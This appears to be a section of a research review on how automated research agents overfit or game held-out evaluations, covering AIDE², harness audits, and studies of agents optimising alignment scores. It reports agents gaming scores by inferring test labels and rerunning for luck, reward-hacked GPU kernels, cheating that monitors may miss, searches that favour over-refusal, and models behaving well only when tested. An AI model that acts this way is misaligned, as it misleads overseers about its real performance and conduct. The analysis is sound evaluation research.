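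It also can't detect proxy failure. The harnesses that exploited the answer pattern in LiveMath relied on a one-sentence rule telling the model to choose the option that mentions a stronger result. A reproducer could follow that rule without seeing any search questions, and the false gain would remain.

### What the theorems cover

The theorem for one-bit feedback covers the explorer's own models, and its intervals hold however the explorer uses the replies. The theorem for short summaries covers only the reproducer's model, so a reproducer that matches the explorer suggests that the explorer's method was simple too, but doesn't formally guarantee the explorer's score. Bertran and colleagues propose that short descriptions explain why machine-learning benchmarks have survived so much reuse. Their results fit that explanation, but they tested one family of agents over at most several hundred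 rounds, and other explanations, such as the similarity between models, could also be true.

Like the earlier guarantees, both theorems fail if the language model has memorised held-out data. Suppose it memorised the CIFAR-10 test labels during its original training. A summary of a few tokens could then make the reproducer use those labels, and the resulting model would depend heavily on the search set even though the summary is short. The union bound over possible summaries fails here because it assumes that the model produced from each summary is independent of the search set. The guarantee for one-bit feedback fails in the same way, since even the explorer's first model could depend on memorised labels.

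Bertran and colleagues offer some evidence against this. The explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and performance fell when summaries became very short. The researchers also barred pretrained models for ImageNet. They cite the small gaps between search-set and final-test scores as well, but those gaps can't settle the question because, for most of the datasets, the researchers made the two sets by randomly splitting a standard evaluation set. A model that had memorised the whole evaluation set would do equally well on both.

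A weaker form of the problem is harder to rule out. Researchers developed many of the standard recipes for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by tuning on the same public images that supply both halves. A language model that knows these recipes starts with the results of that tuning, even if it has memorised no labels. Bertran and colleagues suggest repeating the experiments on data collected after the language model's training ended.

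## Experiments that rewrite agents to raise an average held-out grade

The agents in the previous section searched for better models while their own code stayed fixed. Other experiments search for a better agent. Each version of the agent works on a set of tasks, a script scores its work on held-out data, and an outer loop keeps or discards the version based on its average score. The outer loop therefore directly optimises the generalisation score G, with equal weight on each task.

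### How AIDE² grades an agent

Srikanth and colleagues call their system AIDE². It starts from a simple research agent that improves code by trial and error, and it grades each version of that agent as follows:

1. The agent receives a task's existing code, a metric and a fixed budget in dollars, which pays for both the language model and the experiments.
2. The agent writes new versions of the code and sees a public score for each, until the money runs out.
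3. The agent chooses one version to submit.
4. A script scores the submission on private data that the agent never sees.

AIDE² runs each task several times and averages the private scores. With T tasks, the grade of agent a is

g(a) = (1/T) Σ rₜ(x̂ₜ),

where x̂ₜ is the agent's submission for task t and rₜ is its private score. The tasks come from three families: training machine-learning models, writing heuristics for programming-contest problems, and improving harnesses.

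A second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best version so far. The rewrite becomes the new best version only if its grade is higher. The second agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the agents under test ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

Keeping the public and private scores separate favours agents whose solutions generalise. Suppose one agent's solutions average 0.90 on public data and 0.70 on private data, while another's average 0.80 and 0.78. Selection by public score would favour the first agent, but AIDE² favours the second. In practice, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best version on the public signal. Srikanth and colleagues use "first-order generalisation" to mean gains that carry over from the public signal to private data within each task.

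The outer loop still uses the private data to choose between agents, so the winning grade has the usual selection bias. Improvement on tasks that never influenced the selection is second-order generalisation, and only outside benchmarks can measure it. The second agent can also examine the files that each evaluation leaves behind.

One accepted change shows that the outer loop could interact closely with the evaluation. On one task, the private scoring script failed on all test cases if any one failed, and the final agent includes a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair, which seems fair, but some of the rise in the grade may come from it rather than from better research.

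### What the rising grade shows

The main run produced 99 rewrites in eight days. AIDE² accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites in two further runs.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. Suppose all 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only by luck. The second agent would beat the first with probability 1/2, the third would beat both with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of new bests would be

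1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

Seven or more would occur in about 11 per cent of such runs, and two or four would be unremarkable. (Some rewrites crashed and received no grade, which lowers these figures slightly.)

The size of the rise is better evidence, though luck could explain part of the rise. Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs. If each grade had a standard error of 0.01, the best of 100 equally good agents would score about 0.025 too high on average, a third of the observed rise.

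A lucky grade also affects the later search. Suppose the best agent so far has a true grade of 0.760 but scored 0.770. AIDE² will then probably reject a rewrite with a true grade of 0.765, although it is better. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VHarness-SRSI*, call this bias champion inflation. They study harnesses for answering questions about videos, and they break down a candidate's measured lead over the current best into

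measured lead = true gain + validation fit − champion inflation + noise.

Validation fit is how much better one harness suits the particular validation questions than the other does, beyond any difference in their ability to answer new ones. Only the true gain carries over to new questions.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the improved agent was better at running the outer loop. They did three 50-step runs with the agent from step 47 in that role and three with the human-built agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one, and they consider the comparison inconclusive.

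### Results on outside benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues ran four agents on benchmarks that had not influenced the search. ALE-Bench contains difficult optimisation problems from programming contests, and MLE-bench and FML-bench contain machine-learning tasks. These three resemble the selection tasks but share no problems with them. In the fourth benchmark, based on WeatherBench 2, an agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the selection tasks. Each figure below is a mean with one standard error, and higher is better.

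| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest performance) | MLE-bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | FML-bench (improvement, %) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Final agent (step 85) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
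| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beats the starting agent on all four benchmarks, by 2.6 to 7.4 standard errors if the errors are independent. This is good evidence of second-order generalisation, because overfitting to the sample of selection tasks would not help on these benchmarks.

The final agent's advantage over the human-built agent is less clear. It is far ahead on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent scored no better than the simple starting agent, but its leads on MLE-bench and FML-bench are only about 1.1 and 0.2 standard errors.

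AIDE² accepted two more rewrites between steps 47 and 85. They clearly improved results only on ALE-Bench, and the small changes on the other three benchmarks were within the error. Much of the improvement that transferred had therefore occurred by step 47.

The weather result is striking but comes from one task, with three runs per agent. Both improved agents found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods in every run. The other two agents reached a comparable solution in at most one run each, which explains their large standard errors. More runs would reduce those errors, but testing how widely the skill extends would require more tasks from unfamiliar fields.

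The gains also depended on the language model. With a budget of $20 per run, the final agent using Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 on ALE-Bench, while the starting agent using the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796. On MLE-bench, there was no clear difference between the starting and final agents when both used Fable 5.

All five researchers work at Weco, which two of them co-founded. Weco sells a platform on which agents write and test code, according to the notes for Jiang's talk *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*. The company therefore benefits commercially if such agents appear to improve, and it also built the agent that serves as the human baseline. To show that this baseline is strong, Srikanth and colleagues compared it with six other agents on FML-bench. It scored highest, though by small margins, and they left out the agent that the benchmark's creators had introduced.

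### Speedups that disappear in use

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a type of task left out of the selection. The agents wrote GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one step of a neural network's computation on a graphics processor. While working, an agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then inserted the kernel into a program that trains a whole network and measured the speedup there.

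They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. A combination counted as reward hacking if the kernel had a speedup above 1.02 times in isolation and either kept less than half of that speedup in training or crashed there. A kernel that ran 2.4 times as fast in isolation but only 1.1 times as fast in training would count.

The rate was 55 per cent (21 of 38 combinations) for the starting agent, 39 per cent (15) at step 47 and 32 per cent (12) for the final agent, compared with 39 per cent (15) for the human-built agent. The fall from 21 to 12 is about twice its standard error if the combinations are independent, but they probably are not, since one kernel can appear in several training programs. The difference between 12 and 15 could easily be due to chance.

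This measure also counts a kernel written with no intent to cheat that happens to suit the test input better than the training program. An agent that never achieved a speedup above 1.02 would have a rate of zero, so the rate needs to be read alongside the speedups that survive.

Srikanth and colleagues stress that the loop never explicitly optimised for less reward hacking. But it optimised for this indirectly, because a solution that does well only on the public score lowers the private grade. Every code-writing prompt in the final agent also includes a reminder that a private test will follow and that robust solutions are preferable. That reminder could explain part of the fall in reward hacking, although they did not test which rewrites caused it.

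### Rules that also work on held-out games

Ding and colleagues developed Harness-Delta Attribution to find out where a harness's gain comes from. The method splits the gain on the search set into three parts:

- **Test-time scaling.** The researchers let the original harness use the language model as much as the improved one does, for example by running it several times and taking a vote. Any resulting gain counts as test-time scaling.
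- **Overfitting.** An auditing agent, with human review, disables rules in the improved harness that exploit peculiarities of the benchmark. The resulting loss counts as overfitting.
- **The remainder.** This is an upper limit on general improvement, because the audit may miss some rules.

In one case, a small model solved 13 more of 48 programming problems with its improved harness. Three of those gains came from a rule that warned the model against long patches, because successful fixes in the search set had been short. Another three came from using the model more. The other seven came from changes such as a message telling the model when an edit had not changed any file.

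Ding and colleagues examined 25 combinations of model, benchmark and improvement method. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54 per cent of the gain on average and test-time scaling for 14 per cent.

In 16 of the 25 combinations, they also tried a common safeguard, giving the optimiser detailed records from the search set but only an average score from a separate validation set. Choosing the harness with the best validation score, instead of the best search score, improved test results in ten cases and worsened them in six. The small validation sets may be one reason for these mixed results, as they had only 18 questions for LiveMath and 24 problems for SWE-bench Verified. A success rate near 50 per cent on 24 problems has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

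More validation data would not have helped with ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent does household chores such as heating food and putting it on a table. For the smallest model, the optimiser produced a harness that solved all 50 search games without calling the language model. The harness consisted of 503 lines of fixed rules, including a table of likely places to find 47 kinds of object. It also solved 93.3 per cent of the 120 test games.

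To make the test demanding, Ding and colleagues left three of the game's six task types out of the search set. The excluded types made up 75 of the 120 test games. The rules still worked because the same simulator runs all the games, with the same objects, appliances and commands. The harness had a rule for cooling things in the fridge, although the search set contained no cooling tasks. Ding and colleagues suggest that the optimiser, Claude Opus 4.8, had already learned about this popular benchmark in training.

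Whether the result counts as a failure depends on the goal. The harness is cheap to run and reliable for someone who needs chores done in this simulator, but it is worthless as a test of planning by language models because the model does nothing. A held-out set from the same simulator cannot distinguish these cases. This is proxy failure in the sense used here, as it was in LiveMath.

Even the part of the gain that remains after the audit may not carry over to test problems. For two models on SWE-bench Verified, the audit found neither overfitting nor test-time scaling, yet their revised harnesses did worse than the originals on test problems.

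### An instruction meant for new users

Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, treated each person as a separate task and sought a single instruction that would help a language model adapt to anyone. The instruction told the model to turn a person's past choices into a short profile, then use it to predict how that person would label new items. The outer loop kept the model's weights fixed and rewrote the instruction based on mistakes on 40 users. It kept the version with the highest average score on 30 others.

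The final test used another 200 users. Accuracy at predicting which of 15 categories a user would assign to a news article was 76.5 per cent with the optimised instruction and 77.5 per cent with the original, hand-written one. Predictions of product ratings were also slightly worse with the optimised instruction. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the search brought no detectable benefit.

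Byrne and colleagues compared selection and test scores for nine variants of the news experiment, which differed in features such as the number of training users. The selection score was higher than test accuracy in every variant, by 9.4 percentage points on average. The variant with the highest selection score, 87.2 per cent, scored 75.5 per cent on the test. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.47, which is not significant with nine variants (p = 0.20).

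They attribute the gap to overfitting on the 30 selection users, but that probably explains only part of it. Each user contributed eight items, so an accuracy near 77 per cent on all 240 has a standard error of about 2.7 points if the items are independent. The best of ten equally good instructions would then score about 4 points too high by chance. The selection items also came from users' histories, whereas each test user had one separate item. If the separate items were harder, a similar gap would appear in every variant, as it did.

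Scoring the original instruction on both sets would help separate these explanations. Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison in their video experiments. Hand-written harnesses did equally well on validation and held-out questions, so the gap for automatically improved harnesses must come from the search.

The weak correlation in the news experiment is also hard to interpret. Test accuracy ranged only from 74.0 to 77.5 per cent across the nine variants, and each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so even a good selection score could not reliably rank them.

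Byrne and colleagues offer a deeper explanation, that the selection score did not reward adaptation. When they built each profile from another user's history, the score on the 30 selection users fell from 83.3 to 80.0 per cent, which was not significant. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the benefit of using the right history runs from −5.0 to +11.7 points, so a large effect remains possible. On the 200 test users, a standard method that builds profiles from users' own histories scored 74.5 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent for profiles from a random user. The right history therefore probably matters, but 30 users were too few to show it.

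### Why the results differ

| | Selection tasks | Final test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | three families of research task | four other benchmarks, one in a new field | clear gain over the starting agent |
| ALFWorld harness | 50 games in one simulator | 120 games in the same simulator | near-perfect score from fixed rules |
| Instruction for user profiles | one kind of prediction for 30 users | the same kind of prediction for 200 users | no detectable gain |

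The diversity of the selection tasks probably helped AIDE², because a trick for one task affects only one term of the average. In ALFWorld, by contrast, a table of household objects helps in every game. With twelve tasks, for example, raising the score on one by 0.3 raises the grade by 0.025, the same as raising every score by 0.025. Averaging over diverse tasks therefore reduces the gain from narrow tricks but doesn't rule them out. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) evolved harnesses on a single suite of tasks in each field. It reports that earlier methods kept little of their gain on other benchmarks and that several ended below the starting harness. This fits the explanation, though no study here varied diversity alone.

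The number of candidates does not explain the difference. AIDE² tried 100 agents and its gains transferred, while the search for a user instruction had a small budget and found nothing. The amount that luck adds to the best score also grows only slowly as more candidates are tried.

The room for real improvement probably mattered more. The starting agent in AIDE² copied its entire history into each new prompt, and some of its runs on the outside benchmarks ended early because the prompt became too long for the language model. The final agent used a short summary instead, which made prompts about fifty times shorter by the end of a run on ALE-Bench and FML-bench. Such a change helps on almost any long task. The original user instruction had no comparable fault, so differences between its rewrites were mostly noise.

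How much a result shows depends on how different the final tests are from the selection tasks. The user instruction failed even on new people doing the same task, which is strong evidence against that search. When the final tests are close to the selection tasks, as in ALFWorld, success may come from a peculiarity they share. AIDE²'s success in weather forecasting is harder to explain that way.

Lin and colleagues separately tested how the amount of detail the optimiser sees affects overfitting. In one version, the optimiser saw only whether each answer was right, along with counts such as the number of video frames used. Other versions added the text of the questions and records of the model's work, and then the video frames. The average gap between validation and held-out accuracy grew from 2.0 points with the least information to 3.2 with the most. The outer agent in AIDE² could also examine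 detailed records, so limiting it to grades might reduce overfitting, but would also leave it less information for diagnosing faults.

Always building on the highest-scoring agent may not be the best rule. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of evolving agents, and the highest-scoring agent did not yield the largest mean improvement in any of its four pools. All sixteen evolved agents also lost some tasks they had previously covered while gaining others, which an average can hide. A separate selection set, which AIDE² lacks, would give a less biased basis for choosing between its agents from steps 47 and 85.

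## Reports of automated researchers optimising alignment scores

The searches in the last two sections mostly raised measures of ability, such as accuracy on photographs or performance in programming contests. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published two studies in which agents raised scores from alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents in the April study could request their score as often as they liked. The August study combined several benchmarks and gave the agents no access to two further tests.

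### Performance gap recovered

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), study an analogous problem in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. The weak model (the teacher) labels examples and makes some mistakes. The strong model (the student) trains on those labels, and the question is how far it can surpass its teacher. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

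PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the ceiling is 80 per cent and the student reaches 75 per cent. The student recovers 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, has a PGR of 0.

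Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents try to raise this number in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code. Each started from a different and deliberately vague research direction. They worked a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

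The agents reached a PGR of 0.97. Two of the researchers had earlier reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four published methods. With the teacher and ceiling in the example above, these scores would correspond to accuracies of 79.4 and 64.6 per cent.

### Which data returned scores

The chat data had a training split for the teacher, a training split for the student, and two test splits. One test split came from the same collections as the training data (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3), and the other came from different ones (RM-Bench and RewardBench 2). Wen and colleagues removed the training and test labels from the agents' workspaces. Agents sent their test predictions to a remote service, which returned the PGR as a score, and they could submit an unlimited number of times.

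Both test splits therefore guided the search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was essentially a validation set. They describe no third chat split that stayed unseen, so the 0.97 is the best result on data used in the search. Drawing one split from different collections made the target broader, but that split was no longer an independent check once the agents received its scores.

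Luck in choosing among many methods probably explains only a small part of the agents' lead over the human researchers, which was 0.74 in PGR. If the test set had 2,000 examples and the gap between teacher and ceiling was 20 points, an accuracy near 80 per cent would have a standard error of 0.9 points, or about 0.045 in PGR. The best of 1,000 equally good methods would then score about 0.14 too high if their errors were independent. But adaptive reuse of the test set and gaming can both inflate a score much more.

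### Why limiting submissions helped little

The agents gamed the score in several ways. Some exploited regularities in the data that predicted the labels without the teacher. Some repeatedly selected lucky training runs and built on them. Some inferred test labels from the scores they received, and others found correct answers in a way that bypassed the supervision problem. The researchers had predicted none of these methods, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which announced the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

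Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was extreme, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and gamed the score in the same ways.

The bias from luck grows slowly with the number of attempts, so limiting submissions reduces it only modestly. If the candidates are equally good and have independent errors, cutting 1,000 submissions to 100 removes less than a quarter of the bias. A limit also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting regularities in the data, because it can find and exploit them without requesting a score.

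The test split from different sources didn't expose these shortcuts either. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the test examples meant to differ from the training data, because those examples contained the same patterns, such as the answer pattern in LiveMath.

### Transfer to other tasks and to production

Wen and colleagues reserved the mathematics and coding datasets for testing whether methods found on the chat data would work elsewhere. Both tasks required a model to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. They applied two of the agents' methods to each dataset without changing the methods' components, but allowed themselves to retune settings such as the learning rate. They do not say which data they used for the retuning.

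The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which Anthropic describes as double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

The mathematics result is better evidence than the 0.97, because neither labels extracted from the chat test set nor choices that happened to suit that set would help on mathematics. However, the result doesn't show that the method works with other models.

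The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method treats the teacher's labels as noisy versions of the true ones. It estimates how the teacher's error rate varies between examples and combines this with the strong model's initial judgement to give each label a probability. The student trains on these probabilities, and its predictions help revise them for the next round. In this trial the method gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise.

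Wen and colleagues attribute this to the strong model's initial judgements, which were too weak to correct many labels. They had elicited those judgements only in the simplest way, as a forced choice between A and B, and suspect that a richer method would do better. The announcement describes the method used in the trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical report gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, well below the best. The trial therefore shows that one method's good research score did not carry over, but it didn't test the method that scored 0.97.

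### Raising several safety scores together

In the August study, Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, one at a time, in open models with two to seven billion parameters. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, each of which had about 30 minutes to run on one graphics processor. The rules barred the agents from using benchmark data or imitating a stronger model's answers.

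The score was the geometric mean of the safety gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve on all of them to score above zero. After each attempt, the agents received this mean, the gap closed on each benchmark and a verdict on general capability. They submitted trained models instead of predictions, which makes it much harder to work out individual test labels from the scores.

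| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed on the search benchmarks | Setting of the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | text-adventure games |
| Deception | stating what the model privately knows to be false | 82% | new incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | obeying instructions hidden in material being processed | 79% | an agent using tools |
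| Jailbreaks | complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% | an unseen family of disguises |
| Social bias | letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% | scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | revealing personal information inappropriately | 57% | cases under European data-protection law |
| Power seeking | acquiring power covertly or harmfully | 41% | games absent from the search set |
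| Hallucination | making claims a source doesn't support | 40% | consistency of summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | answering confidently without knowing | 39% | science questions |
| Sycophancy | giving way to a user's stated belief | 26% | false premises over several turns |

An agent that never sees test examples can still overfit a benchmark, because choosing among noisy scores is enough to cause some overfitting. Chen and colleagues' claim that it cannot is therefore too strong. The benchmarks averaged about 200 examples each. If an untrained model scores 0.6 on each of four such benchmarks and a trained one scores 0.8, which closes half the gap, the geometric mean has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The best of 150 equally good methods would then appear about 9 points too high if their errors were independent. The real bias is probably smaller, because every method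 faces the same examples. Luck of this size could matter for sycophancy but could not produce most of the gains in the table.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven. But the humans had up to eight hours per idea and received no scores, so the comparison partly measures the value of feedback. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest.

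### What the capability check can detect

A model can avoid many failures by becoming less useful. For instance, a model that has lost the ability to follow instructions will never comply with a disguised harmful request. The evaluator therefore tested each trained model on 300 questions of academic knowledge, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 tasks with precise instructions. It rejected a model if the 95 per cent confidence interval for any of these scores fell entirely below the untrained model's interval.

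That rule permits large losses in accuracy. With 200 items and an accuracy near 75 per cent, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so a model passes unless its accuracy falls by about 12 points. A standard test of the difference between two independent scores would detect a fall of about 8.5 points, and comparing answers item by item would usually detect smaller falls.

Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Mathematics scores fell by 10 points for the reward-hacking method. Chen and colleagues say the capability check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. Anthropic said in its August announcement that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim by Chen and colleagues.

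### The hidden benchmark as a selection set

Each failure also had a hidden benchmark, which tested the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting. The agents could not read its data, which was stored under a separate user account. For all ten failures, the method that scored highest on the search benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. Only the search scores determined which method was compared with the untrained model, so the hidden scores did not influence that choice.

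The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, and Chen and colleagues call it a validation set for that choice. This should bias the chosen method's score only slightly, since the best of three equally good candidates scores about 0.85 standard errors too high on average. Still, an unbiased result for the chosen method has to come from data that wasn't used to choose it.

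Petri is an automated audit in which one language model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. In the ten main runs, nobody used Petri scores to select a method. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The same was true when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

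Improvements in the audits did not always match those on the search benchmarks. In three-turn audits, the chosen method lowered the deception rating from 7.5 to 5.7. If 1 is a perfect rating, this closes 28 per cent of the gap, compared with 82 per cent on the search benchmarks. The prompt injection rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which closes 86 per cent of the gap, compared with 79 per cent in the search. The deception figures show that a method can close most of the gap on one measure while leaving most of it open on another, but they do not prove overfitting, because the scales differ.

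For these two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking had a rating of 5.4, no worse than the winner's 5.7. On prompt injection, a middling method lowered the untrained model's rating by 6.2 points, and the winner lowered it by only a further 0.4. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top may therefore have improved little besides the score on the search benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including that the small models were already close to the safest behaviour they could reach, and four methods per failure are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

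Benchmark scores and audit results diverged more clearly in another experiment, in which the researchers repeated two searches but accepted only proposals that a language model judged to be novel. On power seeking, the new winning method closed 41 per cent of the gap, the same as the original winner, but was far safer in the audit. On sycophancy, the novel method had a higher benchmark score than the original, 34 against 23 per cent, but did worse in the audit. Selecting on benchmark scores alone would not have favoured the safer method in either case.

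### Searching against a single benchmark

The previous section suggested that narrow tricks help less when tasks are diverse. Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by letting agents optimise a single benchmark. In a run on prompt injection, the best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on the benchmark the agents had optimised. On two other benchmarks from the usual search set, it closed 2.0 and −11.9 per cent, where the negative figure means the model got slightly worse.

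A plot of the same run also appears to show a gain of 69.4 per cent on the hidden benchmark. If so, the method did well on the test meant to check whether it generalised, even though it failed on two other benchmarks for the same failure. A single hidden benchmark can share a feature with the search set by chance, and only further benchmarks would reveal this.

A larger version of the experiment used jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed between 24 and 79 per cent of the gap, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then tested each team's winner on three other benchmarks that measure refusal of harmful requests. Each winner changed the untrained model's average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

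The jailbreak experiment also showed that a narrow score can reward excessive refusal. Its runs had a further check that rejected models for refusing too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1 per cent of the gap, compared with 28.6 per cent for the accepted ones. Some rejected models complied with as few as 6 per cent of harmless requests. Without the check, the search would have favoured models that refused almost everything.

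### How far monitoring can establish a cheating rate

The August study checked for cheating before and after each method ran. Beforehand, one language model read the code for forbidden data or imitation of a stronger model, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. Afterwards, a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 5 read the full record of each attempt in sections, including the agent's reasoning, and rated how suspicious it was. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged records in full. This process found cheating in 39 of 1,601 records (2.4 per cent), and the researchers excluded those attempts. Only one of the 39 had reached the top three for its failure, and the researchers had not reported any of them as methods.

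Two-thirds of the 39 attempts, including failed ones, were reruns of an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues cite PostTrainBench (2026) as earlier evidence that such agents are prone to cheating. The benchmark tests whether agents can automate the training that follows a language model's initial training on text.

The 2.4 per cent is a rate of detected cheating. With 39 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 1.7 to 3.2 per cent, but the number of missed cases is a larger uncertainty. If every detected case is real and the monitor catches a fraction r of all cheating, then

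true rate = 2.4% / r.

If the monitor catches 80 per cent of cases, the true rate would be 3 per cent. The true rate would be 4.9 per cent if it catches half and 12 per cent if it catches a fifth. Chen and colleagues report no estimate of r, so the data do not determine which of these is closest.

The researchers could estimate r by planting known examples of cheating and counting how many the monitor finds. This would cover only the kinds of cheating they thought of, and the agents in the April study had already used several that nobody predicted. Reading a random sample of unflagged records would help to detect other kinds. If careful reviewers read 100 of these records and found no cheating, the rate among unflagged records would be below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That still allows nearly 50 missed cases, more than the monitor found.

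Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor depends on agents revealing their cheating, and training could stop them from doing so. If developers rewarded agents whose reasoning passed the monitor, its verdict would become another optimised score, and agents that cheated without mentioning it would score as well as honest ones.

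One of the remedies that Chen and colleagues propose has the same difficulty. They suggest training research agents to score higher on benchmarks that measure how well the agents' reasoning reveals what they are doing. This might make agents easier to monitor, but it would need tests of candour not used in the training.

### When the audit becomes the target

Chen and colleagues used Petri as a final test only in the ten main runs. In three further experiments, they used it as the search set. In two of these, twelve agents worked for a week to improve larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, on ten safety dimensions at once. Every submitted model went through 548 audit conversations.

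A plain geometric mean over ten dimensions would often be zero, because the models were already close to safe on several and had little room to improve. The researchers instead took the geometric mean over only the dimensions that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on one dimension and leaves the other nine unchanged therefore scores 8 per cent (0.1 × 80), while one that closes 20 per cent on all ten scores 20 per cent.

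The best accepted methods scored 21.6 per cent on the smaller model and 38.7 per cent on the larger one, and both improved all ten dimensions. Only models that refused more harmless requests scored higher. One submission reached 48.0 per cent on the smaller model, but the evaluator rejected it for over-refusal, which was the reason for 69 of its 73 rejections.

The accepted winners barely passed the check. On the smaller model, the winner's rating for over-refusal was 1.047, compared with 1.011 before training, on a scale where 1 means no unjustified refusals. The lower end of its confidence interval exactly matched the limit. The larger model's winner passed by 0.001. These are tiny amounts of refusal, but they illustrate a general effect of letting a search test hundreds of candidates against a limit. The highest scorers tend to sit just inside the limit, and some will have passed because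 of a favourable measurement, so the limit becomes part of the objective.

In the third experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65 per cent of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closes 72 per cent on the same audit. This comparison favours the automated method, because its result is the best of many attempts and was selected using that audit. Chen and colleagues report no audit held out from the search, so these three experiments provide less evidence of generalisation than the ten main runs.

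### Behaving well only when tested

Scores for ability and scores for behaviour support different conclusions. A model that solves new mathematics problems without access to the answers must have some ability to solve them, but a model that refuses to deceive during a test has shown only that it refuses in situations like the test. It could behave differently when it detects no sign of a test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell when it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

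A simple calculation shows how this can mislead a search. Let q be the share of test conversations that the model recognises as tests, a the rate at which it behaves well in those, and b the rate at which it behaves well in the others. Its score is

qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose q is 0.5 and a and b are both 0.6, so the score is 0.6. If a training method raises a to 1 and leaves b unchanged, the score rises to 0.8. In ordinary use, where the model might mistake one conversation in a hundred for a test, the rate of good behaviour rises only from 0.600 to 0.604. No part of the search has to aim for this result, because the outer loop uses only the total score and keeps any method that raises it.

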